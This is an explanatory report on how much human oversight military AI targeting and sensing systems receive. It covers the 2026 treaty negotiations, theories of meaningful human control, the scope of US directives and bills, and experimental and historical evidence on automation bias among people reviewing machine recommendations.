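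The treaty's members met in November 2026 to decide what to do with the text. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The US favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) reports that the members gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to elaborate an instrument and put off deciding whether it will be binding. Løvold, who supports a treaty, writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that the mandate was narrowed overnight. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed, reportedly because Russia objected to both. States therefore still have no binding definition of human control.

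### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers had already tried to define the phrase the diplomats were negotiating. In a 2018 paper, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven started from a theory that a person controls an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. They turned this theory into two conditions for human control over a machine.

Their tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Suppose a commander wants to destroy a launcher but would hold off if it were parked beside a school. A system that cannot recognise a school, or that gives it no weight, does not track the commander's reasons. Adding a second officer to approve the strike does not change that unless the officer can see the school.

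The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may justly hold them responsible. A signature on a form is therefore not enough. If the duty officer who signed for the system does not know that its model was trained on desert images, the outcome does not trace back to the officer in the required sense.

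Neither condition requires a person at the controls. A simple air-defence system might meet both with nobody approving each shot, because engineers wrote its rules and a captain who understands them switched it on. Having a human in the loop is also no guarantee, since such a system might meet neither condition. This account is more useful than checking whether a person approves each action, but it is harder to apply because tracking comes in degrees and the theory doesn't specify how much is enough. With a trained model, engineers can judge tracking only through tests.

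### Spreading oversight across an organisation

One person can rarely supply everything that tracking and tracing require. In 2021, Ilse Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum proposed a framework that divides this work among three layers. The technical layer contains the controls built into the machine, such as a limit on where it may fly. The socio-technical layer covers the operators and how they work with the machine. The governance layer contains the institutions that make people explain their actions, such as a ministry or parliament. The framework covers each layer before, during and after deployment, giving nine places to look for gaps. In the launcher search, engineers might test the model thoroughly beforehand and parliament might investigate afterwards, while nobody outside the unit checks anything during the campaign.

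Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as a deliberate human activity that reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. It consists of monitoring a system and intervening when judgement, set criteria or the law call for it. Between monitoring and intervening, someone has to assess how serious a problem is and decide what to do. If any of these four steps fails, oversight does not prevent the harm. For example, an officer may correctly identify a decoy and decide to refuse the strike, but the refusal has no effect if it arrives after the missile has been launched.

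Gaube and colleagues also distinguish types of oversight by timescale. Real-time overseers correct single outputs. Systemic overseers, often developers, look at results over days or weeks and retrain or redesign the system. Compliance overseers enforce regulations and contracts. An organisation may do one of these well and have nobody assigned to another.

### A five-part test

The four steps show what an overseer needs. Monitoring takes information. Assessing a risk takes competence, and time to use it. Deciding and intervening take authority, along with a control that works. Tracing adds that someone must be able to answer for the result. That gives five questions to ask about any step between the sensor and the decision:

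- Information: can someone see enough of the data, and of what the system dropped or assumed, to notice an error?
- Time: can they check before the output takes effect?
- Competence: do they know what the system does badly, and what an error would look like?
- Authority: can they refuse, change or stop the output, and will the system obey?
- Later accountability: can an investigator establish who decided what, on which information, and make that person answer for it?

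A good score on one question does not make up for failing another. An analyst who cannot open an image has no more control with a whole day to review it than with ten seconds. Different people can hold different parts of the oversight role, as Gaube and colleagues allow, but the parts must then connect. If an analyst has the information and a commander has the authority, the analyst's doubts must reach the commander before the strike. Accountability also depends on the other four, because it is unfair to blame people for errors they could not have caught.

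The test is about people, so it covers tracking only indirectly, because overseers cannot be competent in the required sense unless somebody has tested what the system responds to.

### Three hard cases

| | Analyst who cannot open the image | Commander who loses contact | Logged system that nobody watches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Label, score and coordinate only | Good before launch, none afterwards | Complete, but unread until later |
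| Time | Enough | Enough before launch, none afterwards | None before the system acts |
| Competence | Little use without the image | Must foresee how the system will behave | Depends on who reads the log |
| Authority | Can refuse each alert | Exercised in advance | Can only change future operation |
| Later accountability | Falls on the wrong person | Strong | Strong if someone has to answer for the log |

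The analyst works with a satellite that sends down only text, and receives the 170 alerts from the strict threshold in the earlier example, 70 of them real. Without the images, two alerts with the same score look the same. Approving every alert lets through all 100 false alarms, while refusing every alert loses all 70 launchers. Refusing every alert below 0.90 sets a higher threshold, which software could do alone. The analyst can improve on the model only by using information the model lacks, such as the fact that a coordinate falls inside a scrapyard.

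This arrangement has a human in the loop but fails the test on information. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when it gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. After a wrongful strike, the record would show the analyst's approval, although the engineers who chose to send text had more influence on the outcome. Sending a small image with each alert would fix much of this problem but use more bandwidth.

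Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to hunt launchers in one valley for 40 minutes, with at most two strikes, and jamming cuts the link after ten minutes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that people can lose it at one level and keep it at another. By that definition, the commander no longer controls which vehicle the drone picks but may still control the mission, provided the drone stays within its limits. Armies have long accepted something similar with artillery, since a gunner cannot recall a shell, although a shell lands within minutes on a spot that a person chose.

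How much control the commander keeps depends on how quickly their information goes out of date. If there is a 1 percent chance each minute that civilians arrive beside a launcher, the chance that they arrive is about 26 percent over the remaining 30 minutes and about 5 percent over five minutes. A drone that stopped attacking five minutes after losing contact would avoid most of the added risk, though an enemy could disable it by jamming. Control also depends on the type of target. The ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A missile launcher remains a military object, but a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be an ordinary bus again by the time a weapon reaches it. Tight limits on time, area and target type can satisfy the test if the commander understands the drone well enough to set them, but a broad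 order to attack any hostile vehicle cannot.

In the last case, software redirects satellites all night and stores every image, score and command, but nobody is on duty. Nobody can stop a mistake as it happens, so there is no real-time oversight. Systemic oversight could still be excellent. An engineer who reads a month of logs might discover that the software keeps neglecting a wooded valley, which an officer watching one redirection at a time would probably miss.

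Whether that is enough depends on how much harm a mistake does and whether anyone can undo it. If the software points a satellite badly, the agency usually misses a picture and can try again on the next pass, although it may lose a moving launcher for good. If the same software fired missiles, reading the log in the morning would be too late to prevent the harm. Even for satellites, the agency has to give someone the job of reading the log and the power to change the system. Gaube and colleagues include "deliberate" in their definition because oversight doesn't arise unless an organisation assigns it.

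### Are the standards too vague to enforce?

Critics object that words such as "meaningful" and "appropriate" give an inspector nothing to check. A rule is enforceable only if an outsider can tell compliance from a breach. If a government decides what level of judgment is appropriate, it can call whatever it did appropriate. Russia's position that states should choose the forms of control allows this internationally, and the "system design" exception in Kelly's bill could allow it inside the Pentagon.

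Defenders of open standards reply that the standard has to depend on context, because no single figure suits every weapon. Suppose a law required 30 seconds of human deliberation before any engagement. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers nine kilometres in that time, so the rule would make a ship's last line of defence useless. For a strike on an apartment block, 30 seconds could be far too short. Kelly's bill covers the ship's case with a clause that protects systems for intercepting incoming threats, as long as their design includes human supervision. Drafters would need many such clauses to replace the word "appropriate" altogether.

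The law requires drivers to take "reasonable care", an open term that people roughly understand because courts have applied it in thousands of public cases. Military AI has no comparable body of rulings, and secrecy makes one unlikely to develop soon. This weakens the comparison as a defense of open wording in oversight rules.

A better answer is to keep the open standard but require a military to record, before each mission, who supervises the system, what they will see, how long they have, and where and for how long the system may operate. An investigator can then establish whether a drone flew for 40 minutes or 50. The December 2025 draft moved in this direction by limiting targets, duration, area and number of engagements, and the ICRC urged states in August not to lose that level of detail. Human Rights Watch similarly told delegates that how a text characterises control matters more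 than which term it uses.

Written limits would expose a commander who broke them, but a government could still set them too loosely, for example by allowing a week when an hour would do. States would also still have to argue about how much control is enough.

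## Which rules cover sensing systems that carry no weapon

Limits on time, area and type of target suit a drone that carries missiles. But most of the launcher search runs on unarmed satellites and office software, which the main US rule on military autonomy does not cover.

### What Directive 3000.09 excludes

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, applies to the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. Its exclusions include "unarmed platforms", however autonomous they are, and autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". NGA and the NRO belong to the Defense Department, so the directive applies to them as organisations, but it does not apply to an imagery satellite or to a separate model that searches the satellite's pictures.

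The exclusion depends on where the software is installed rather than what it does. Under the directive, semi-autonomous weapon systems include those that use autonomy to acquire, track and identify potential targets, or to cue them to an operator. A model that finds launchers therefore has to meet the directive's standards when it runs on an armed drone but not when it runs on an unarmed satellite, even if its alerts lead to the same strike.

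Those standards address several of the problems with filters. Tests must be realistic and include an enemy who adapts, for instance by putting nets over launchers. The military service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for new tests, such as the first snow, which might halve its detections. The relevant staff must be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources.

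In the launcher search, the seven steps from collection to recommendation fall outside the directive. The decision and the strike fall inside it if the commander uses a semi-autonomous weapon, such as a missile that homes in on a vehicle the commander has picked. The directive also excludes munitions that an operator guides manually, and gives laser-guided ones as an example. If the commander used one of those, all nine steps could fall outside the directive.

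A lawyer could argue that the directive has a wider scope. It takes its definition of "weapon system" from the Pentagon's dictionary, which includes the related equipment a weapon needs to be self-sufficient. A broad reading of that definition might include targeting software. The argument is hard to make for the satellite, because the directive separately excludes unarmed platforms.

Sensing software is still subject to the five ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020 for all its AI, which the directive restates. One of them calls for auditable methods and data sources, but the principles do not name an official who must approve a satellite's detector or a test that the detector must pass.

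### The revision due in September 2026

The 2023 text replaced one from 2012. President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the 2023 text by early September 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline, so this section describes the scope of the 2023 text.

Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who was given the job of updating the directive in 2022, told NOTUS that the current version was written to adapt to new technologies. He is not very worried about a revision because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. That is reasonable for weapons, but adaptable wording does not bring an unarmed satellite under a directive that excludes it by name. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions because people disagree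 about what counts as an autonomous weapon, but the directive would still exclude an unarmed satellite under any definition of autonomy.

The Pentagon has also described Directive 3000.09 as stricter than it is. An official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The 2023 text requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a commander can exercise before launch, but it does not require an operator in the loop. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention, and it sets out how senior officials approve such weapons.

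### An undefined term in the Coons–Reed bill

Congress spent much of 2026 considering whether to put rules like these into law. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, copies much of the directive, including its exceptions for unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems. But the bill also requires reviews of any "artificial intelligence capability" that the Pentagon develops or fields, and it does not define that term. Whether the bill covers the launcher detector depends on which provision takes precedence.

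On a narrow reading, the exceptions exclude everything that is not a weapon, and "artificial intelligence capability" means AI inside or supporting a weapon. The sponsors' summary, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026), gives this reading some support because it describes a framework for "AI-enabled autonomous weapon systems".

On a broad reading, the exceptions apply only to weapons, because the bill introduces them as "categories of autonomous weapon systems". AI capabilities would then stay covered whether or not they are part of a weapon. The bill's risk levels support this reading. An AI capability goes into the higher level if it uses data protected by privacy or health-records law. Missiles rarely use such data, so the drafters must have had some office software in mind.

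The broad reading is also hard to apply because the review questions were written for weapons. Before development starts, an under secretary would have to verify that the capability completes "engagements" within the time and area a commander intends, or else stops and requests more input, but a ship detector does not engage anything. Neither reading fits the whole text, and Congress could settle the matter by defining the term.

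If the broad reading is right, the launcher detector would need one review before prototyping and another before use, and each would last three years. The reviewer would have to confirm that someone is monitoring for changes in the surroundings and the input data that could make the detector fail. The detector would also fall into the higher risk level because missing launchers would severely affect its mission.

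That classification would change little. Coons and Reed's summary describes a system that scales human oversight to risk, but the bill adds only one duty for AI capabilities at the higher level, a privacy assessment. The bill also sets the levels for AI capabilities by harm to data and to the mission, rather than by danger to human life, the measure it uses for weapons, so a detector could lead to a wrongful strike without anyone having assessed it for that danger.

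The bill's clearest rule on sensing would bar the Pentagon from using AI without a warrant to monitor, track or profile people inside the United States, except in activities that other law permits. The exceptions for unarmed platforms and non-weapon systems do not apply to this ban, so it would cover an unarmed surveillance drone.

### The House text and influence on decisions

A House Armed Services subcommittee's draft of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* takes a different approach, based on what a system's output is used for. It would require the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09 and related policies to cover AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about force. The revised policies would also have to set requirements for approval, testing, human involvement and auditability.

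The draft's examples include operational planning, target development and engagement recommendations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Maven Smart System's purposes include all three. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that the provision would be a "big change". He said that in conventional planning many people with different expertise check one another, while it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached its decision.

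The words "intended" and "materially influence" determine how far up the chain the House draft extends. Software that ranks strike options is plainly intended to influence a decision about force, but a satellite's vehicle detector might have been built to map traffic and only later used by a targeting cell. The table applies each text to parts of the launcher search.

| Part of the launcher search | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Coons–Reed bill | House committee text |
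|---|---|---|---|
| The model drops the shape that scored 0.62 | Outside | Inside on the broad reading only | Inside if the model is meant for finding targets |
| A detection redirects the second satellite | Outside | Inside on the broad reading only | Arguable |
| Fusion software shows two sightings as one launcher | Outside | Inside on the broad reading only | Probably inside |
| Software offers the options of watching or striking | Outside | Inside on the broad reading only | Inside |
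| A homing missile hits the vehicle the commander picked | Inside | Inside on the broad reading only | Inside |

The Coons–Reed bill may not cover a missile whose target a person selected. Such a missile is semi-autonomous, and the bill regulates autonomous weapons. Unlike the directive, the bill does not mention semi-autonomous weapons in its main requirements.

The House wording covers more of the search than the other two, but it would leave the Pentagon to write the requirements. The Pentagon could then exclude satellites by deciding that their influence on decisions about force is not material.

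### How far the defence bill has got

Both approaches went into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets US defence policy. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's version largely follows Coons–Reed and adds substantial parts of Senator Kelly's bill. The committee's version also requires records and means of stopping a system, and provides for a repository of incidents.

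The House committee approved its version in early June by 44 votes to 12, and the Senate committee followed that month by 18 to 9, the trade publication MeriTalk reported. The full House had passed its bill by mid-October, as Cooper and Burke (2026) note in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The Senate stalled in July, when a vote to end debate on whether to take up the bill got 50 votes to 46 but needed 60 to succeed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

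Both chambers released new versions on 8 December, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). They still have to approve the same text and send it to the president. The December versions may have kept, changed or dropped the AI provisions from June, so for now those provisions are evidence only of what each committee wanted. The House's December text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, also contains the year's intelligence authorization act, so Congress could use the same law to set rules for spy agencies.

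### Rules for intelligence agencies

The rules for intelligence agencies come closer to covering the launcher search than the weapons directive does. In October 2024 the Biden White House issued a framework for AI in national security. It required agencies to warn readers when an analysis they circulated was based solely on AI output. NGA's "machine-generated" border would help meet that requirement. The framework also barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people.

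The framework classed a use of AI as high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks, such as to safety or human rights. Such uses needed a risk assessment, testing and human oversight, and agencies had to list them in an annual inventory. The 0.87 detection could qualify if a commander relied on it to order a strike. The shape that scored 0.62 is harder to fit into this test, because no one received that detection and so no one could base a decision on it.

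In January 2025, Trump revoked the executive order behind the framework and ordered a review of policies made under it. In June 2026, he directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, as Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. The 2024 safeguards may no longer apply, because they were presidential policy, which a later president can replace without a vote in Congress.

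Older directives govern the reports that intelligence analysts write. Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty and separate evidence from assumptions. Directive 206 requires them to cite sources. In the launcher search, an analyst following both directives would tell the commander that the report is based on a model's detection and a radio intercept, and would explain how confident to be in each.

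These standards apply only to what reaches the analyst, who can cite a detection with a score of 0.87 but not an image that a satellite overwrote. An alert that goes straight from a model to another satellite may never appear in an analytic report, so the agency could fully comply with both directives while nobody examines how the filter performs.

### The European Union's exclusion

The European Union's AI Act, the broadest AI law in force in any major economy, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion covers private companies as well as governments. EU lawmakers reasoned that international law is a better framework for military AI, and that the EU treaties leave national security to member states.

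The word "exclusively" matters for sensing because the same products often have civilian and military buyers. If a company sells a ship detector to fisheries inspectors and to a navy, the Act applies to the product because of its civilian market, with requirements that depend on the civilian use. The Act does not cover the navy's own use, or a detector built only for the navy. The fisheries version might therefore be better documented than the version that helps to choose targets.

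A defence ministry can write a broader rule for itself, as Britain's did with JSP 936. That rule is not limited to weapons, so officials do not have to decide whether a satellite is part of a weapon to apply it.

### Can suppliers' terms fill the gap?

Where public rules are missing, a company can restrict its product by contract. The Pentagon set out to end that practice in the AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026, which gave officials 180 days to put language permitting "any lawful use" into AI contracts. The strategy also lets a group of officials waive requirements that do not come from statute, including those in internal directives. This is one reason it matters whether Congress puts oversight rules into law.

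Anthropic would not give up its two exceptions, on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February 2026 that current models are not reliable enough to fire weapons without a person. On surveillance, he argued that AI can combine scattered, often legally available data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the law has not caught up with this.

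Pentagon officials answered that they planned neither use and that the law already limits both. Their main objection was that a company should not be able to veto lawful military decisions. Commanders, unlike company executives, answer to elected leaders, and a contract term that stops a model from working during an operation could get people killed. The official who spoke to NOTUS said responsibility for lawful use lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

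The Pentagon is right that private contracts are a poor way to make public policy, because their terms are mostly secret, differ between suppliers and can change at the next renewal. But allowing "any lawful use" protects people only as far as the law does, and the law sets few limits on unarmed sensing. Anthropic's concern about surveillance falls within this gap, since a system can track people without carrying a weapon.

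The outcome of the dispute makes little difference to the launcher search. Even if Anthropic's two exceptions applied in full, the image model could still drop the shape under the net, and software could still redirect the satellite. Claude could still draft the report that leaves the shape out, as long as a commander decided whether to strike. NOTUS reported that Claude helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Anthropic's terms did not rule out such support for human planners.

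Contract terms have other limits as a form of oversight. Each contract covers only one supplier's product, while the launcher search uses models and software from several. A supplier may also not be able to see how a customer uses its model on a classified network. And the Pentagon moved to replace Anthropic, so if one company insists on a term, the Pentagon may only shift the work to a company that does not.

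### Should rules for weapons extend to sensors?

The case for extending weapons rules to sensing systems is that a weapon can work perfectly and still hit the wrong target. NOTUS noted that early in the war with Iran, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that they had listed as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. Testing the missile would not have prevented this mistake, which bad data can cause with or without AI.

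Directive 3000.09 is badly suited to mistakes of this kind. It aims to minimise "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target. A commander who strikes a school because it was mislabelled did intend to hit that building, though not to hit a school. The directive was written mainly to deal with weapons that depart from their orders, rather than orders based on false information.

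Excluding sensors also makes the rules depend on how a system is designed. A detector on the same drone as the missile has to meet the directive's standards for testing and monitoring, but a detector on a satellite that sends coordinates to the missile does not. A programme manager in a hurry therefore has a reason to choose the satellite, even if it gives the commander less information.

The laws of war require attackers to take feasible precautions to verify a target, whatever sensor found it. Defenders of the narrower scope can argue that this duty already covers the gap. But it falls on people at the end of the chain, who may be unable to see what the filter dropped, and it does not require anyone to test a detector before a war begins.

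A more practical objection is that broad rules would burden harmless systems. The model that finds launchers might also count fishing boats or map floods. Suppose the Pentagon had 1,000 AI capabilities and the broad reading of Coons–Reed covered them all. If each review were valid for three years, one under secretary's office would have to renew about 333 a year, more than one every working day, in addition to reviewing new capabilities. The bill would reduce the load by accepting "substantially similar" variants without a fresh review, but officials would then have to decide whether a retrained model is still similar. With that workload, reviewers would probably start approving forms without much thought.

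Delay can also do harm. If a review holds up a better detector for six months, analysts spend those months with one that misses more launchers. Retired Air Force Lt. Gen. Bill Bender told Air & Space Forces Magazine that planning and targeting tools need legislative oversight, but he warned against constraining AI unnecessarily and expected the rules to be hard to loosen as the tools improve. Coons and Reed argue in their summary that oversight makes confident adoption possible and is "not a brake". Their claim is more plausible if oversight is limited to a few consequential systems than if it also covers a thousand minor ones.

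The House committee's approach answers much of this objection because it regulates the use, not the technology. A flood-mapping model would need no special review until someone wanted to use it to find targets. It would then need tests on camouflaged vehicles, an estimate of how many it misses, and a named official to approve it. Redirecting a satellite for a closer look could stay under lighter rules, since an unneeded image usually does little damage.

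Such a rule would have to bind the people who use the output as well as those who build the model. Otherwise an agency could approve a detector for mapping, and a targeting cell could read its alerts on a shared map without knowing that nobody had tested the detector for targeting. Agencies could label each detection with its approved uses, much as NGA uses a border to mark machine-made products. The label would have to stay with the detection when it is combined with data from other sources.

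## Whether a person's approval catches the machine's errors

Armed forces usually answer worries about a detector's mistakes by pointing to the person who approves its output. In remarks broadcast by Democracy Now!, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle*, a commentary in Global Security Review, describes several checks on each target: analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review it and a commander decides. Both accounts identify who is responsible for a strike, but neither gives evidence of how many errors these people catch.

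### Four premises

The argument that approval catches errors rests on four premises:

1. When the machine is wrong, the reviewer can see something that reveals it.
2. The reviewer has time to judge what they see.
3. The reviewer is willing to disagree with the machine.
4. A refusal stops the action.

Approval catches an error only if all four premises hold. If each holds 80 percent of the time, given that the earlier ones hold, reviewers would catch 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent, of the errors.

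The fourth premise is the safest for a human in the loop, because the system cannot act without approval. In Maven Smart System, a user can refuse a strike by not ordering it. A human on the loop has the harder task of interrupting something already under way. The other three premises depend on what reviewers see, how long they have and how they treat a machine's advice.

### Automation bias and its opposite

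Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it does not flag. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, as when an officer approves a strike on a truck because the screen wrongly labels it a launcher. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because no alert appeared, as when an officer sends a convoy through a valley that looks clear on the screen. Approving alerts one by one can prevent only errors of commission, because the commander never reviews an object whose score is too low to trigger an alert, such as a shape under a net that scores 0.62.

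People also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, when they reject a machine's output even though it is more reliable than their own judgement. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

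Accurate machines can make automation bias worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has just approved 200 correct alerts has little reason to check the next one closely. Language models can make errors harder to catch because, as cep points out, they can present a wrong answer in the same fluent, confident prose as a right one. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) adds that developers optimise many of these models for user engagement, which can encourage people to defer to them.

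### Experiments with friendly and enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the largest experiment on this question in a military setting, recruited about 1,000 adults from the general public in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, with some features partly or fully hidden.

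After most answers, participants received advice that the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They were told that this adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds in which they got advice. When the advice came from an AI, people with the least background in AI had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer, people with a moderate background 25 percent, and people with the most 16 percent. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, and that more knowledge corrects this.

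These numbers measure how much people relied on advice, which is not always a bias. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, or 53 percent, which is barely better than chance, so they had good reason to take advice.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, where one of the researchers works. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

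| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer, all rounds | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| After advice from a well-tested source | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| After advice from a source still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| After advice from an AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| After advice from a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |

The overall rates are higher in the paper's summary statistics, at 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for the public, but the gap is similar in proportion. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias and have better calibrated trust. They consider military education a likely cause but acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

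A simpler explanation for much of the gap is that the cadets were better at the task. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the public, so they needed advice less. The cadets did pay attention to how well tested the adviser was, which the public hardly did. But the adviser described as well tested was wrong as often as the other, so the experiment doesn't show that responding to the description improved the cadets' decisions.

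The experiment also differs from targeting in ways that probably make reviewers look better than they are. Participants gave their own answer before they heard the advice, whereas an officer approving a target usually sees the machine's label first. Every round showed an aircraft, so the experiment could not detect errors of omission. Cadets took the survey for a little course credit, and no commander was waiting for their reply.

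That last difference affects the third premise, that the reviewer is willing to disagree. Kahn and colleagues note that people tend to blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. This might make a reviewer quicker to refuse a strike, but an officer who expects blame for letting a launcher escape could have the opposite incentive. Opinio Juris argues that current tests of AI models reveal little about either case because they do not examine how people use the models under stress and within a chain of command.

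### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate accidents, killing three people. According to Horowitz and Kahn, failures in the system's automated tracking and in the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft contributed to both. They describe a series of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. The organisation's habit of defaulting to the automated settings then made that error more likely to lead to a launch.

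The first three premises were all weak in the Tornado case. The crew saw the aircraft only as a symbol on a screen, and the symbol was wrong. The British inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide, and that Patriot crews trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms. The crew could have prevented the launch, but these conditions favoured agreeing with the machine.

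The Vincennes crew would have done better to accept its system's output, while the crews in the Patriot accidents would have done better to reject theirs. A rule of always trusting the machine, or always doubting it, would therefore fail. Each crew needed evidence from outside the system to know whether the output was right.

### The dispute over Lavender

Lavender is an Israeli military system that helped identify suspected militants in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing anonymous intelligence officers, reported that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly checking that the target was a man. Responsible Statecraft, which opposes such uses of AI, repeats the report and calls the process rubber-stamping. Just Security cites reporting that operators often treated Lavender's recommendations as if they were human decisions.

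The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts must independently examine whether each target is lawful. Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. They argue, citing later press reporting, that Lavender's use reflected how much confidence commanders required before a strike.

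These accounts conflict less than they seem to. An army can require independent checks while some of its officers spend 20 seconds on each one. And if commanders accepted a low level of confidence, more wrong names would have reached the reviewers, however long each review took. A log would settle much of the dispute if it showed when each reviewer opened a file, what they looked at and when they approved the name.

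The system's error rate is also uncertain. cep quotes Jessica Dorsey of Utrecht University as saying that only around 90 percent of the targets identified were legitimate. If that is right, reviewers had to catch about one wrong name in every ten.

### What witnesses told Congress

At a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) in Military Times. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) announced the hearing. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and an ethics centre at the University of Massachusetts Boston.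 None represented the Pentagon, so the hearing is better evidence of what critics fear than of how US reviewers work.

Critics are concerned about AI's role in military decisions as well as its labeling errors. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a June briefing for diplomats, says that militaries are bringing AI into decisions about whom to target, what force to use and how to weigh expected harm to civilians. A reviewer can compare the label "launcher" with a photograph, but an estimate that a strike will kill two civilians is much harder to check because nothing on the screen shows who is inside a building. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, adds that these systems produce more recommendations, faster, and that people have difficulty verifying them independently.

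### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a system nominates 1,000 targets a day. The table shows how much work it takes to review them all.

| Time per nomination | Total time | People on eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 1 |
| 2 minutes | 33 hours | about 4 |
| 15 minutes | 250 hours | about 31 |

If each approval takes 20 seconds, one officer can handle them all with time to spare. A commander who wants 15 minutes of scrutiny for each one needs 30 more people with access to the images and the right training and security clearances.

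At 15 minutes each, reviewing the roughly 340 targets a day that US forces struck in Iran would take 85 hours, or about 11 people. In exercises, the US Army corps that used Maven matched an Iraq-war targeting cell of more than 2,000 people with about 20. Adding 11 reviewers would have brought its staff to about 31, still a tiny fraction of that cell's. A shortage of review time in a planned campaign is therefore largely the result of staffing choices. A Patriot crew cannot gain time by adding staff, because the speed of an incoming missile sets the deadline.

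More time helps only if reviewers use it to find errors. If a share *e* of the machine's nominations are wrong and reviewers catch a share *c* of those errors, then a share *e*(1 − *c*) of all nominations are errors that get through. If *e* is 10 percent, 100 of the 1,000 nominations are wrong. Raising the share that reviewers catch from 20 to 80 percent reduces the number that get through from 80 to 20.

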